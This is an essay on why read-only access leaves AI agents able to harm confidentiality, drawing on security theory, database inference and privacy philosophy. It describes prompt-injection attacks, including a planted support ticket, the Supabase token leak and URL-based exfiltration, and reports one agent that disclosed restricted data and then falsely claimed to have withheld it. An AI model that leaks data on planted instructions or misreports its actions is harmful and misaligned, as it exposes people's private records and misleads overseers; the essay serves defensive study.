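# Why read-only access does not make an agent harmless to the data it observes

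## What read-only access restricts and what it leaves open

Read-only access is permission to view or query data without creating, changing or deleting it. Databases, file systems and office software have long offered it to people who need to consult records but not edit them. Companies now also give it to AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to pursue a goal over several steps by calling tools. A read-only agent can search a mailbox, open a spreadsheet or query a customer database, but it cannot change them.

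An agent with read-only access can still do harm. It may read things its task doesn't require, or combine records to infer a fact that none of them contains. It may repeat what it read to the wrong person, or leave copies that someone later uses for another purpose. A ban on writing prevents none of this, so the rules for what an exploring agent may read and keep still have to be decided.

### What happens to a record after an agent reads it

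Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, treat agency as a matter of degree, with very little in an image classifier and more in a language model that can plan and book a holiday. The difference lies mostly in the tools. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text. To open a file, it has to write a tool call, which is a request that names an outside function and the details to pass to it. A separate program, the client, sends the request to the server that holds the data and adds the result to the context, the text the model works from.

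Suppose a company has lost track of which team runs which of its computer systems. It asks a read-only agent to find out, and gives it access to the staff directory, calendars, support tickets and expense records. The directory lists teams and managers, the tickets show who fixed the payroll system when it last broke, the calendars show who attends its maintenance meetings, and the expense records show which department pays for its licence. In one ticket, Ana, who manages the payroll system, replies to Ben, a colleague whose sick pay was wrong. From this ticket the agent learns who runs payroll, but also that Ben has been off sick since March.

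The agent's search for "payroll" has to pass a permission check before it returns anything. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the client checks each call against rules that deny, then rules that ask the user, then rules that allow, and applies the first match. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the software, not the model, enforces these rules, so a prompt cannot loosen them. The server must also have proper access controls under the specification in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). These controls do restrict the agent, but they typically depend on the caller, the tool and the location of the data, not on whether the task needs Ben's ticket.

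Once the call is allowed, the server returns a copy, often with more data than the task needs. *AgentRaft* (2026), a study of how agents pass data between tools, calls this *data over-exposure*. In ordinary software, the term means that a server returns a whole database object when the screen needs only a few fields. In the Model Context Protocol specification, the sample result for a tool that lists users gives every user's name and email address, once as a sentence and again as structured data. Microsoft's *Understand tools in AI agents* advises developers to enable only the tools a task needs, partly because that limits how much output enters the context.

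The model then reasons over all the material in a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. That sequence includes Ben's sick leave, Ana's job title, and any calendar or expense claim the agent has already opened. The ticket system can block the agent's next search, but it cannot remove the copy the agent already has.

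The agent's answer can also expose data. It only needs to say that Ana's team runs payroll, but a careless agent might quote the ticket as evidence and reveal the sick leave to everyone who consults the finished list. Agents are often careful about this, but *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents (2026)* found that although they were generally aware of what was sensitive, they did not reliably keep it out of what they sent. One agent disclosed risk information meant only for supervisors and then falsely reported that it had withheld it.

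Two further copies of the data may outlast the task, one in a log and the other in the agent's memory. Chan and colleagues note that the deployer, the organisation that operates the agent, can in principle see all the data the agent takes in, but may choose not to store it out of respect for privacy. Without a log, nobody can check what the agent read, but a log creates another copy of Ben's ticket, perhaps visible to people who could never have opened the original. Agent memory consists of the notes and summaries an agent keeps from one task to the next. Agent frameworks frequently keep persistent memory and user profiles, according to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), and leaks from such stores are hard to remedy. A note that Ana manages payroll does little harm, but if the agent saves the whole ticket and the company later deletes the original, a record of Ben's sick leave remains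 in a place where few people would think to look.

The agent changed nothing in the ticket system but still wrote to several other places. "Read-only" describes what the agent can do to the source and doesn't cover the copies it made elsewhere.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers distinguish integrity, which means that only those with the authority to alter data can do so, from confidentiality, which means that data does not reach the wrong place. Together with availability, these form a standard triad, which *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools for agents, uses to classify the damage such tools can do. The study's list of what can leak from an agent extends beyond passwords to the user's prompts, the agent's memory, its knowledge base and the record of the run.

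Read-only access protects the integrity of data and most of its availability, since an agent that cannot delete a database cannot deprive anyone else of it, except by flooding it with queries. One of the safety problems Willison sees in coding agents is that they can accidentally delete the wrong files or clear a production database. A restriction on writing removes that danger for the data it covers, whether the model is confused, badly instructed or under an attacker's influence. GitHub explains that when its server is in read-only mode, an agent can read code, issues and proposed changes but cannot push changes.

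Read-only access prevents an agent from changing or deleting data, but it gives confidentiality no comparable protection. Leaks are also harder to repair than deletions, because a company can restore a deleted table from a backup but cannot make a reader forget what it contained.

### Why designers treat reading as safe

The clearest statement of the usual view is in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems that Anthropic introduced in 2024, as Granados (2026) recounts in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. By July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. Since March 2025 the author of a tool has been able to attach four hints to it:

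| Hint | What it indicates | Assumption if missing | Example of client behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool modifies its environment | It does | If read-only, skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether a change destroys something or only adds | It destroys | If destructive, show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | It is not | If safe, retry after a failure |
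| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside entities | It does | If so, examine the output for untrusted content |

The defaults are cautious, and a client must distrust hints from untrusted servers, because a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Once a client accepts the label, though, it applies the fewest checks to reading. Other products follow the same convention. Claude Code needs no approval for file reads. GitHub's *allowing tools* explains that the company's command-line assistant searches and reads automatically but needs explicit approval for edits. Docker has the same default for its agent software, and Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* recommends a mode called "Run safe defaults", which automatically approves read-only actions. GitHub promises "context without risk" in the guide to its server.

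Letting an agent read files without asking permission can be reasonable, because people who have to approve every action soon approve whatever they are shown. Willison relays a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which a vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. A dialog before every file read would probably protect very little and would use up the attention that people need for dialogs about deletion. But the absence of a dialog does not mean that reading carries no risk.

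Only about 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only mode, according to the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol. This figure measures caution about letting agents make changes and doesn't show how many people consider what their agent reads.

The maintainers do not claim that a read-only tool is safe. For example, they say a tool that searches emails is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, because the risk depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, and a hint describes only the tool it is attached to. Hints also don't enforce anything. To guarantee that data cannot leave, the maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the machine. GitHub and OpenAI have co-written a proposal for labels that would mark data as sensitive or untrusted. It was still a draft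 in mid-2026, when the Model Context Protocol group on tool hints counted six proposals for changing the hints. The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

Some products have begun to distinguish among read-only actions. In a later version of its permissions guide, Anthropic lists read-only commands that now trigger a permission prompt in Claude Code's manual mode. One shows running programs in a form that could print their environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. Another is any command that names a Windows network path, because merely opening the path can send the user's credentials to the machine at the other end. A separate setting blocks reads outside the working folder. These controls all protect confidentiality rather than prevent changes to files.

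### Data theft, and harm without an attacker

Much of the worry about agents and data concerns theft. Willison argues that theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, takes in content that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. An attacker can exploit this combination through prompt injection, a term Willison coined for text planted in material the agent reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. The attack works because the user's request and the contents of an email or web page reach the model as one run of text, and models do not reliably rank instructions by their source. In the company example, an outsider could file a support ticket containing an instruction for any AI system that reads it to copy the staff directory to an outside address.

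Read-only access sometimes prevents an attacker from getting data out through an agent. In 2025 the security firm General Analysis described an attack on an agent with access to a Supabase database. A planted support ticket led the agent to read a table of secret access tokens and paste them into the ticket, where the attacker could see them. Without write access, the agent could not have pasted them. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, acknowledges this protection but still sees "enormous risk" in a read-only connection. Data may still leak in other ways, including through actions that look like reading. For instance, when an agent requests a web page, whoever runs the site receives the page's address, which can contain data. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used this method to make Anthropic's Claude reveal a user's name, home city and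 employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

Defences against prompt injection have improved quickly. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode. In this mode, software rather than the user reviews the agent's actions. Willison would like more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop a malicious software package that the agent mistakes for a legitimate one and installs.

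Even if the defences hold, most of the harm that a read-only agent can do needs no attacker. *AgentRaft* concerns legitimate sequences of tool calls that expose too much data during normal operation. This can happen even when Ana, Ben and whoever asked for the list of systems are all honest and the agent follows its instructions exactly.

### Four routes to harm

The simplest way read-only access can lead to harm is out-of-scope reading, where the agent reads data it doesn't need for its task. For example, a search for "payroll" returns every complaint about pay, and the agent opens them all because doing so takes almost no effort. People disagree about whether this wrongs the people who complained if no human ever sees the result. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the answer depends on the norms of the setting the information came from, while European data protection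 law counts even consulting a personal record as processing it.

Inference can do damage even when every read was proper. Suppose an employee's calendar has a weekly block marked "private", her expense records include taxi fares to a street with a cancer clinic on it, and she has filed a ticket asking how to register shorter hours. No record mentions an illness, but an agent with all three in its context could guess that she is ill. A wrong guess would do a different kind of harm.

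When people speak of a leak, they usually mean disclosure. An agent can disclose information in its final answer, but also while it works. For example, if it searches the web for the exact error message in a ticket along with the customer's name, the search company receives both.

Read-only access also doesn't prevent an agent from keeping what it reads and reusing it later. The agent's notes remain after the company gets its list of systems. Six months later, a manager asks the same agent which people in payroll have been unreliable lately, and it answers from those notes without opening any files.

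## What computer security and database theory prove about reading

Computer scientists began studying untrustworthy readers of data about fifty years before language models were connected to email accounts. Security researchers studied where a program could send what it had read, and database researchers studied what a person could infer by combining query answers that each looked harmless. Both groups proved general results, but their proofs rely on assumptions that don't always hold for AI agents.

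### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagines a customer who gives private data to a program someone else wrote. The customer has already limited which data the program can read or change, but the program may still do its job badly or pass the data to the program's owner. Bad work shows up in wrong results, while a leak usually leaves no trace. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it cannot send information to anyone but its caller.

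Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program could write to a file in its owner's directory, send a message, or store the data until its owner next runs it. It could also encode a few bits in its bill. Another leak requires only permission to read. Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. A program can therefore signal by opening and closing a file it cannot change, while its owner's program keeps trying to open the same file. Each success or failure conveys one bit, and two more files synchronize the sender and receiver.

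Lampson's solution first requires a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next. If it also makes no calls on any other program, it cannot leak. He considers this rule sufficient but "quite impractical", and relaxes it to allow calls to programs that are either trusted or confined themselves. He doubts that anyone can rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, so he offers a plausibility argument that confinement is feasible, not a proof. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

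The agent that looked for the owner of the payroll system meets neither of the original conditions. It keeps notes between tasks, and every tool call invokes another program. Under the relaxed rule, the company would have to trust or confine every server the agent contacts, including any search engine.

### Why a reader of secrets must not write to less secret places

*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) shows, with an example of three users, that ordinary file permissions do not solve Lampson's problem. Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Without altering Tom's file, Dick can copy its contents into a new file and, as the creator of the copy, give Harry access to it. This can happen even if Dick is loyal, because a text editor that Harry supplied could make the copy without Dick's knowledge.

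In the 1970s Bell and LaPadula devised a model that closes this gap with labels such as "unclassified" and "secret" on both data and running programs. It has two main rules:

- **Simple security:** a program may read data only at its own level or below.
- **The \*-property** (pronounced "star property"): a program may write data only at its own level or above.

Suppose Tom and Dick have secret clearance and Harry has none. If Dick's editor runs at the secret level, its copy of Tom's file is also secret or higher, and Harry cannot open it. If the editor runs at the unclassified level, it cannot read Tom's file. The rules would not help if Harry also had secret clearance, since they only restrict flows between levels.

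Bell (1974) explains in *Secure Computer Systems* why the second rule is necessary. A program that can read a secret file while writing to an unclassified one might put secret content in the unclassified file. That file's label would then be wrong, and a system that decides access by labels could no longer control who reads the secret. The system therefore has to forbid programs in advance from having both kinds of access at once. Sandhu describes this as assuming the worst: if a program could carry information from what it reads to what it writes, the system must treat it as having done so.

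By this reasoning, a read-only restriction on the ticket system doesn't block the dangerous writes. If the agent copied Ben's sick leave back into the ticket it came from, only people who could already open the ticket would see it. The danger is that the agent writes it somewhere more people can read, such as the finished list of systems, the log or the agent's notes, which the restriction doesn't cover. The restriction does help when different people can read different parts of the same source, as in the Supabase attack, where the attacker could read the ticket but not the table of tokens.

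The \*-property does not apply to people. A person with secret clearance may write an unclassified memo, because the model assumes people will leave the secrets out. Bell extends this exemption to programs, but only after someone has shown that the program will not mix levels. Today's agents are too unreliable with sensitive data to qualify easily. Without the exemption, an agent that opens one confidential ticket cannot write anything below that level while it retains the contents, and the list of systems becomes confidential too. Researchers have nonetheless begun to build safeguards for agents from such rules, an approach called information flow control.

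### Noninterference

A system can obey both Bell-LaPadula rules and still leak information. In Sandhu's example, a secret program takes up a large amount of memory, and an unclassified program can detect this by requesting memory itself. Lampson called such routes covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information. Without countermeasures, they can carry several million bits per second.

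*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) proposes a definition of security called noninterference, which requires that one party's actions make no difference to what another party sees, however the information might travel. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) expresses this as a comparison between two runs of a system that start from the same point. One run uses a sequence of actions by several users, and the other uses the same sequence with all of Ben's actions deleted. If Harry can ever get a different output in the second run, the system does not secure Harry against Ben's actions. Formally, test(α, a) must equal test(purge(α), a) for every sequence α and every action a of Harry's, where purge removes Ben's actions and test gives the output of a after the sequence.

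This is a very strict standard. If the agent learned who runs payroll from Ben's ticket, deleting the ticket could change the finished list, so Ben's action has interfered with what the list's readers see. The list fails the test even if it contains nothing about his health. A more useful test would change only the reason for Ben's complaint and check that the list stays the same. Rushby's model has fixed outputs, but a language model may give different answers to the same input, so the test would have to compare the probabilities of those answers.

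Real policies need exceptions, and Rushby's report is mainly about how to state them. For example, a policy might let information pass from top secret to confidential only through a trusted component called a downgrader. Rushby proves that if each step a system takes meets certain conditions, information can't take any other route, and includes a computer-checked version of the proof. Deciding what the downgrader should let through is a separate problem. In the payroll example, the language model acts as the downgrader when it writes its answer, so the theorem could show that everything passes through the model but not that the model leaves out what it should.

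### Working out a salary that no query asked for

Keeping individual records away from the reader does not always protect them either. Suppose a personnel database reports only average salaries. The average is 52,000 for all ten staff and 51,000 for the nine without the newcomer. The ten salaries therefore total 520,000 and the nine total 459,000, so the reader can work out that the newcomer earns 61,000 without querying any one person's salary.

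This differencing attack assumes that the averages are exact and that the nine salaries did not change between the queries. If the database rounded both averages to the nearest thousand, the attack would be less precise, but an attacker could still tell that the newcomer's salary was between 51,500 and 70,500.

An obvious defence is to refuse questions about very small groups, and about groups that include nearly everyone. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, proved that this almost never works. They use a made-up database of twelve university employees that answers questions only about groups of two to ten people. Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor, so the database will not answer a question about female computer science professors. A questioner can get her salary from other totals:

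| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---:|---:|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Women who are not computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
| All men | 7 | $104,000 |
| All men, plus any female computer science professor | 8 | $119,000 |

The difference between the first two totals is Dodd's salary, $15,000. The description "women who are not computer science professors" is called a tracker. This one works only for Dodd, but a general tracker, such as "men", works for the whole database. The total for men plus Dodd is $119,000, and the total for women, who already include Dodd, is $90,000. Together these totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the total for all twelve employees, $194,000, again leaves $15,000.

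If the smallest permitted group has k people and the database has n, any description that fits between 2k and n − 2k people can serve as a general tracker. Denning and colleagues conclude that almost every database has one and that it is usually easy to find. Tightening the limits enough to prevent this would make the database useless for statistics. The questioner must still know enough to single out the target. Someone who knew only that Dodd was a woman in computer science would get figures for two people, and her salary would stay secret.

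This attack takes a person some planning, but an agent that runs hundreds of queries for an ordinary pay analysis could end up with all the necessary totals in its context by accident.

### Reconstructing a database from inaccurate answers

Another defence, making every answer slightly wrong, fails if the database answers enough questions. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in 2003.

One version has a short proof. Suppose a database records whether each of 1,000 employees took sick leave this year, and it will count the yeses in any group the attacker names, with an error of up to 10. The attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for a list of 1,000 yeses and noes that matches every reported count to within 10. The true list does, so at least one exists. In the group of people the attacker's list wrongly marks "yes", the true count is zero, so the database reported at most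 10. The attacker's list matches that report to within 10, so the group has at most 20 people. By the same argument, at most 20 people are wrongly marked "no". The attacker is therefore right about at least 960 of the 1,000 employees.

No one could carry out this attack as described, because it requires a question about every possible group, and 1,000 people form 2^1000 groups. Dinur and Nissim also proved that a practical version works. If the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, an attacker can recover nearly all the records by asking about random groups, and the number of questions needed grows slightly faster than the number of people. Random groups are enough because a list with many mistakes will usually give a noticeably wrong count for some of them.

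The square root is a rule about how errors must grow with the size of the database, not an exact threshold for a given company. For a million people the square root is 1,000, so an error of that size is only 0.1% of the population, and statistics can still be useful. For a department of 100 people it is 10, and an error that large could make a count of sick employees meaningless.

### Differential privacy and the cost of 200 queries

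Removing names had also proved inadequate by then. The chapter *Inference Control* in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* describes how people in the mid-2000s used search engines to identify individuals in supposedly anonymous data, including film ratings. Netflix's ratings became the best-known case. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed the theory of differential privacy. Microsoft's *Database Privacy* explains that differential privacy requires a system to behave in essentially the same way whether or not any one individual is in the data.

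The definition compares two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A query program M adds random noise to its answers. It is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any answer. At ε = 0.1, the record can change that probability by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 1.105. If a colleague thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Ben has been off sick, an answer from this program can raise that estimate to at most about 1.1 in 1,000.

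Under the basic composition rule, the epsilons of successive queries add up. An agent that makes 200 queries at 0.1 each has a total epsilon of 20, and e^20 is about 485 million. The same colleague's certainty could in principle rise from 1 in 1,000 to more than 99.999%, so the guarantee provides almost no protection.

Two hundred answers would not necessarily expose Ben, because the total of 20 is only an upper limit. A more advanced composition theorem lowers it to about 9.5, with roughly a one-in-a-million chance that the limit fails. Under that lower limit, the colleague's estimate could still rise to about 93%, but an actual attack might achieve much less. Suppose the agent asks for the same count 200 times, and the standard method adds fresh noise each time. Averaging the answers reduces the typical error from about 14 people to about one, which is the size of Ben's contribution to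 the count. Someone who knew everyone else's records would then have some evidence about Ben, but nothing close to proof.

The usual remedy is a query budget. With a total epsilon of 1, the agent could ask ten questions at 0.1 each, and the database would then have to stop answering. It could instead ask 200 questions at 0.005 each, but the average error in a count would rise from 10 people to 200. An agent that explores by asking many questions therefore gets either few answers or inaccurate ones. The budget also has to cover everyone who might share results, since two colleagues with separate budgets could combine their answers.

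Differential privacy gives no protection against an agent that opens the original records. It suits questions about groups, such as how many people took sick leave, but a company cannot usefully add noise to Ben's ticket if it needs the ticket to find out who runs payroll.

### When permitted records become sensitive together

Designers of classified databases face a related difficulty called the aggregation problem, in which a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. An intelligence agency might give out one employee's telephone number but keep the whole directory secret, because the directory shows how large the agency is and how it is organised.

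Security labels can restrict access to some combinations of information. Sandhu describes a personnel database with separate labels for salary and medical information. A document that combines them carries both labels, and only a reader cleared for both may open it. But combining two unclassified records produces another unclassified record. This follows from the labeling model's assumption that anyone who may see two kinds of information separately may also see the result of combining them.

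That assumption can fail, as it does for the employee whose calendar, taxi fares and support ticket together hint at an illness. A manager might have good reason to see each record but no right to know that the employee is ill. The company could label all three records as medical, but then the accounts department could no longer process taxi fares.

Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, restrict which combinations of files a person may read. Their rule comes from finance, where an analyst with inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitors. A new analyst may open any company's files. Once she has opened Oil Company A's, she may still open Bank A's but not Oil Company B's, and vice versa for the two oil companies. What she may read next depends on what she has already read, so the system has to keep a record of it.

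The rule also restricts writing. Otherwise one analyst could copy Oil Company A's information into Bank A's files, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B might read it. Brewer and Nash argued that Bell-LaPadula labels could not fully express their policy, but Sandhu later showed how to enforce it with labels.

Brewer and Nash attach the access history to a person rather than a running program, because otherwise an analyst could open competing companies' files in separate programs. Similarly, starting a new session clears an agent's context, but a manager who reads the answers from both sessions can still combine them.

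The rule works in finance because people know which companies compete, but nobody could list in advance every combination of calendars, receipts and tickets that might reveal an illness. Brewer and Nash also let everyone read company data once the company's identity is disguised. They assume that readers cannot work out which company it is, and explicitly set aside the problem of inference.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) restates the aggregation problem for AI. Agents read resources d₁ to dⱼ, all with permission, and combine them through a function f into a result r. The problem is to determine whether the person who asked has the right to see r. Tallam states the problem precisely but considers it unsolved in the general case. Common access controls cannot solve it because they check each access separately.

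According to Tallam, AI makes the old problem harder. The function f is a neural network, and nobody has formally specified what it does. Agents may choose their sources as they go, so the system may not know the full set at the start. The recipient may not know where the answer came from. Tallam recommends setting rules about which sources an agent may combine for a given person, enforcing them before the answer goes out, and recording the sources behind each result. Such rules could block combinations that someone has thought of, but the record would only help investigators trace the others afterwards.

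### The limits of worst-case results

These results show what could happen, not how often it does. Bell and LaPadula treat every possible flow as a real one. The tracker reveals Dodd's salary only if someone subtracts the right totals, whether on purpose or by chance, and reconstruction works only if someone asks a great many questions and solves for the records. Only experiments and experience can show how likely an ordinary agent with an ordinary task is to reveal Ben's sick leave.

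By the theory's definition, an agent is completely safe if its output and memory are fully sealed, covert channels included, because it then leaks nothing, however much it reads. Such an agent is also useless, because it cannot give anyone an answer. A company can still reduce leaks by limiting the answers an agent can give. If the payroll agent could return only one name from a fixed list of 32 teams for each system, each answer would carry at most five bits of information. The agent could not quote Ben's ticket, and even a malicious agent could reveal very little by naming the wrong team.

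A sealed agent might still read about Ben's illness without needing to. Confidentiality theorems cover only what reaches somebody else, so they cannot be used to decide whether Ben would have grounds to object to that reading.

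## Whether reading by a machine can wrong anyone: arguments and surveys

An agent that reads Ben's ticket and never mentions his illness may not have wronged him. If so, out-of-scope reading is harmless in itself, and a company needs rules only for what its agents disclose and keep. The best-known argument for this view predates AI agents and concerns government surveillance.

### Posner's objection

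In December 2005 President George W. Bush admitted that he had ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to listen in on some Americans' communications without court orders. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended such programmes in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005), writing that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy".

Posner argued that a computer's sifting does not intrude on anyone, because a computer is not sentient. He also argued that there is far too much data for people to read, so computers first search it for names, addresses and phone numbers that might interest intelligence officers, and people do not see most of the rest. Posner accepted that officers would read what the computers selected. He thought the only valid reason to forbid this was the fear that officials would use the data to blackmail or intimidate political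 enemies. He thought this unlikely, because the American government leaked too much to hide such an abuse for long.

The argument fits the company's search for system owners rather well. A clerk doing the same job would have to open hundreds of tickets and would remember some of them, perhaps including Ben's. If the agent returns only a list of teams and keeps nothing, nobody new learns about his sick leave. The company could fairly claim to have chosen the more private method.

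The law professor Daniel Solove, in a post on the website of his firm TeachPrivacy, objected that Posner's reasoning would let the government put cameras in every home, as long as only computers watched. Solove thought Posner had ignored the power this would give the state, the potential for abuse and the effect on how freely people speak. He also cited a 2004 ruling in which Posner held that disclosing a medical record invades the patient's privacy even if nobody can tell whose record it is. Posner could reply that human beings would have read those records, but the ruling still suggests that he thought people could lose privacy without suffering any practical harm.

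In a later essay, *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, Posner separates a pure interest in concealment from an instrumental one. An example of the pure interest is the embarrassment most people feel if strangers see them naked, even when nothing follows from it. The instrumental interest comes from the fear that someone will use the information against them. A machine without feelings or opinions might not violate the pure interest, but it could still threaten the instrumental one, depending on what happens to the information next.

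### Understanding, consequences and solitude

In *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* (2009), Vincent Müller answers Posner with a dilemma. A machine that analyses personal data either understands the data or does not. If it does, privacy is breached because private information has reached someone who understands it. If it doesn't, a human has to look at the data to complete the analysis, which also breaches privacy.

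Müller supports the second half with the poor quality of computer matches. One American terrorism database held 325,000 names, which officials said belonged to more than 200,000 people. About 32,000 of them were labeled "armed and dangerous" but had the lowest handling code, so nobody would inform the FBI if they turned up. A match was only a reason for a person to look further. Müller adds that a match is too weak to legally justify looking further, because most of the people such a search picks out are innocent.

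Posner could accept much of this. He conceded that officers read the selected records, and his main claim was about the rest. If a computer discards a record without understanding it, and no officer opens it, then by Müller's dilemma the person described in the record has no complaint.

When Müller wrote in 2007, almost everyone agreed that computers did not understand anything, and he assumed that a machine without understanding would need a person to finish its work. An AI agent can now read several hundred tickets, work out who runs payroll and deliver the answer without anyone opening a ticket. If this ability counts as understanding, the agent breached Ben's privacy when it read about his illness. If understanding requires consciousness, the agent may be the kind of machine Müller ruled out, one that completes the analysis without understanding it.

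Another of Müller's arguments doesn't depend on what machines understand. A customer who lets a phone company store call records for billing has not agreed to any other analysis of them. Müller thinks that once the company has the records and a use for such analysis, the analysis will be hard to prevent. Ben sent his ticket to get his sick pay corrected, so the search for system owners is likewise a new use that he has not agreed to.

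In *Computers vs. Humans*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Jay Stanley (2012) rejects intelligence as the test. He quotes a supporter of airline passenger screening who argued that a computer "has no idea what those zeros and ones represent". In his second ACLU post, he replies that people fear eavesdropping because of its consequences, which a stupid machine can cause as easily as a clever person. Software that scans email could alert an analyst or other computers that then treat the sender as a suspect. People talk freely in front of strangers who don't speak their language, and they confide in priests and doctors, who understand them perfectly but keep quiet. Stanley considers the worst observer to be one that understands little but passes its judgments on.

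By this test, the payroll agent does Ben no harm if it forgets his ticket and reveals nothing, but it threatens him if it saves the ticket in notes that his manager can query. This distinction is practical and holds whether or not the agent is conscious. But the test is hard to apply to a voyeur who is never discovered and never tells anyone. Most people would say that he wronged his victim, even though what he saw never affected her life. Stanley answers that embarrassment is a form of fear, but that doesn't explain this case, because the victim never knew she was watched.

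Ryan Calo argues in *Peeping HALs* (2010) that machines that seem to watch people can harm them even if they collect no data, by spoiling the time alone that people need to think and behave without an audience. He cites an experiment in which 96 volunteers could anonymously donate money or keep it. Those who saw a photograph of Kismet, a robot with large eyes and an expressive face, gave about 30% more. In another study, people paid for their coffee more often when a picture of eyes hung above the honesty box. The effect may be weaker than these results suggest, since two meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) found that such images did not reliably increase generosity.

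An agent that searches tickets in the background has no eyes, and people usually don't see it working, so Calo's argument applies to it only once employees know about it. Ben might then write that his pay is wrong without saying why, or he might phone instead, and the company would lose information it needs. This loss depends on what people believe about the agent, so a careful agent that nobody trusts could cause more of it than a careless one that nobody has heard of.

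### Access and control

Whether Ben loses any privacy also depends on what privacy is. Suppose you leave your diary in a café and find it half an hour later on a stranger's table. On the control account, which Julie Inness defended in most detail, you have lost privacy because the diary was out of your control. On the access account, you have lost privacy only if someone opened it. The example comes from Kevin Macnish's *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018), which defends the access account. Macnish argues that if the stranger says she kept the diary shut, you feel relieved because your privacy is intact.

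Macnish applies this to the NSA's bulk collection of internet and phone data, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. In his view, people whose messages the agency stored but never read did not lose privacy, but the agency still harmed them by making them vulnerable and raising the risk that someone would read the messages later. He thinks this harm can be worse than a violation of privacy.

Leonhard Menges (2020), in *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, agrees about the unopened diary but tries to defend the control account. In his version of the story, the stranger has firmly decided to read the last entry and is too strong for the owner to stop. Before she starts, the owner, who is worried about his memory and knows nothing of her plan, asks her to read it. The owner could not have prevented the reading, but it happened because he wanted it to. Menges calls this source control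 and argues that privacy requires this kind of control. On his view, a person who still has it has lost no privacy, even if someone else could take the information at any time.

These accounts differ on whether Ben loses privacy when an agent has permission to open his ticket but never does. On the older control account he may already have lost some privacy, while on the other two he has lost none. If the agent opens the ticket, the answer on the access account depends on whether an agent is the kind of reader that counts. On Menges's account, it also depends on whether the information reached the agent because Ben chose to send it there. Ben chose to tell the payroll team, which is different from choosing to tell the agent.

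The agent cannot undo a loss by forgetting on any of these accounts. A stranger who reads a diary and forgets it has still read it. If the loss was one of control, deleting the agent's context gives Ben back some control from then on but does not change the hours before the deletion. If the agent never counted as a reader, there was no loss to undo, and deletion only removes a risk. Forgetting is still well worth requiring, because the later harms that worry Macnish and Stanley depend on the information surviving.

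### Does the premise fit an agent?

The machines Posner described selected records for a person to read, and nobody read the records they didn't select. An agent can instead tell a person what a record means. If a manager asks it who in payroll has been unreliable lately, it can reply that Ben has been off sick since March, and the manager learns this without opening his ticket. Posner's second reason is therefore much weaker, because people can learn the fact without reading the record. The reason still holds for an agent that can return only a team name from a fixed list.

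An agent can also act on what it reads with no human involved. It might move Ben's request to a slower queue because it predicts that his illness will keep him away. He would then be worse off because of his illness even if no person knew about it, which is a different kind of harm from the political blackmail that Posner feared.

His first reason is harder to refute, because nobody has shown that language models are sentient. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) takes a similar position, that present-day AI does not erode privacy simply by operating. If that is right, the agent's private reading is no worse than a spell-checker's. But the paper also accepts that collecting the data and using the analysis can reduce people's control over who may scrutinise them. A company that deploys an agent has human purposes and decides what the agent opens and who receives the results, so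 Ben can complain about the company's decision without claiming that the agent has a mind.

### Contextual integrity

*Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* also traces how definitions of privacy have become more specific. The simplest forbids access to information about a person. In the 1960s Alan Westin relaxed this to forbid only access without the person's permission. Helen Nissenbaum argued that permission is not enough, because whether people accept a flow of information depends on its setting and purpose.

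Her theory of contextual integrity therefore judges a flow of information by whether it is appropriate under the norms of its setting, not by whether the information is public or private. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example that an employee's privacy is invaded if their medical history reaches co-workers, but not if it goes to a doctor. According to *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), the theory does not equate privacy with secrecy, access controls or informed consent.

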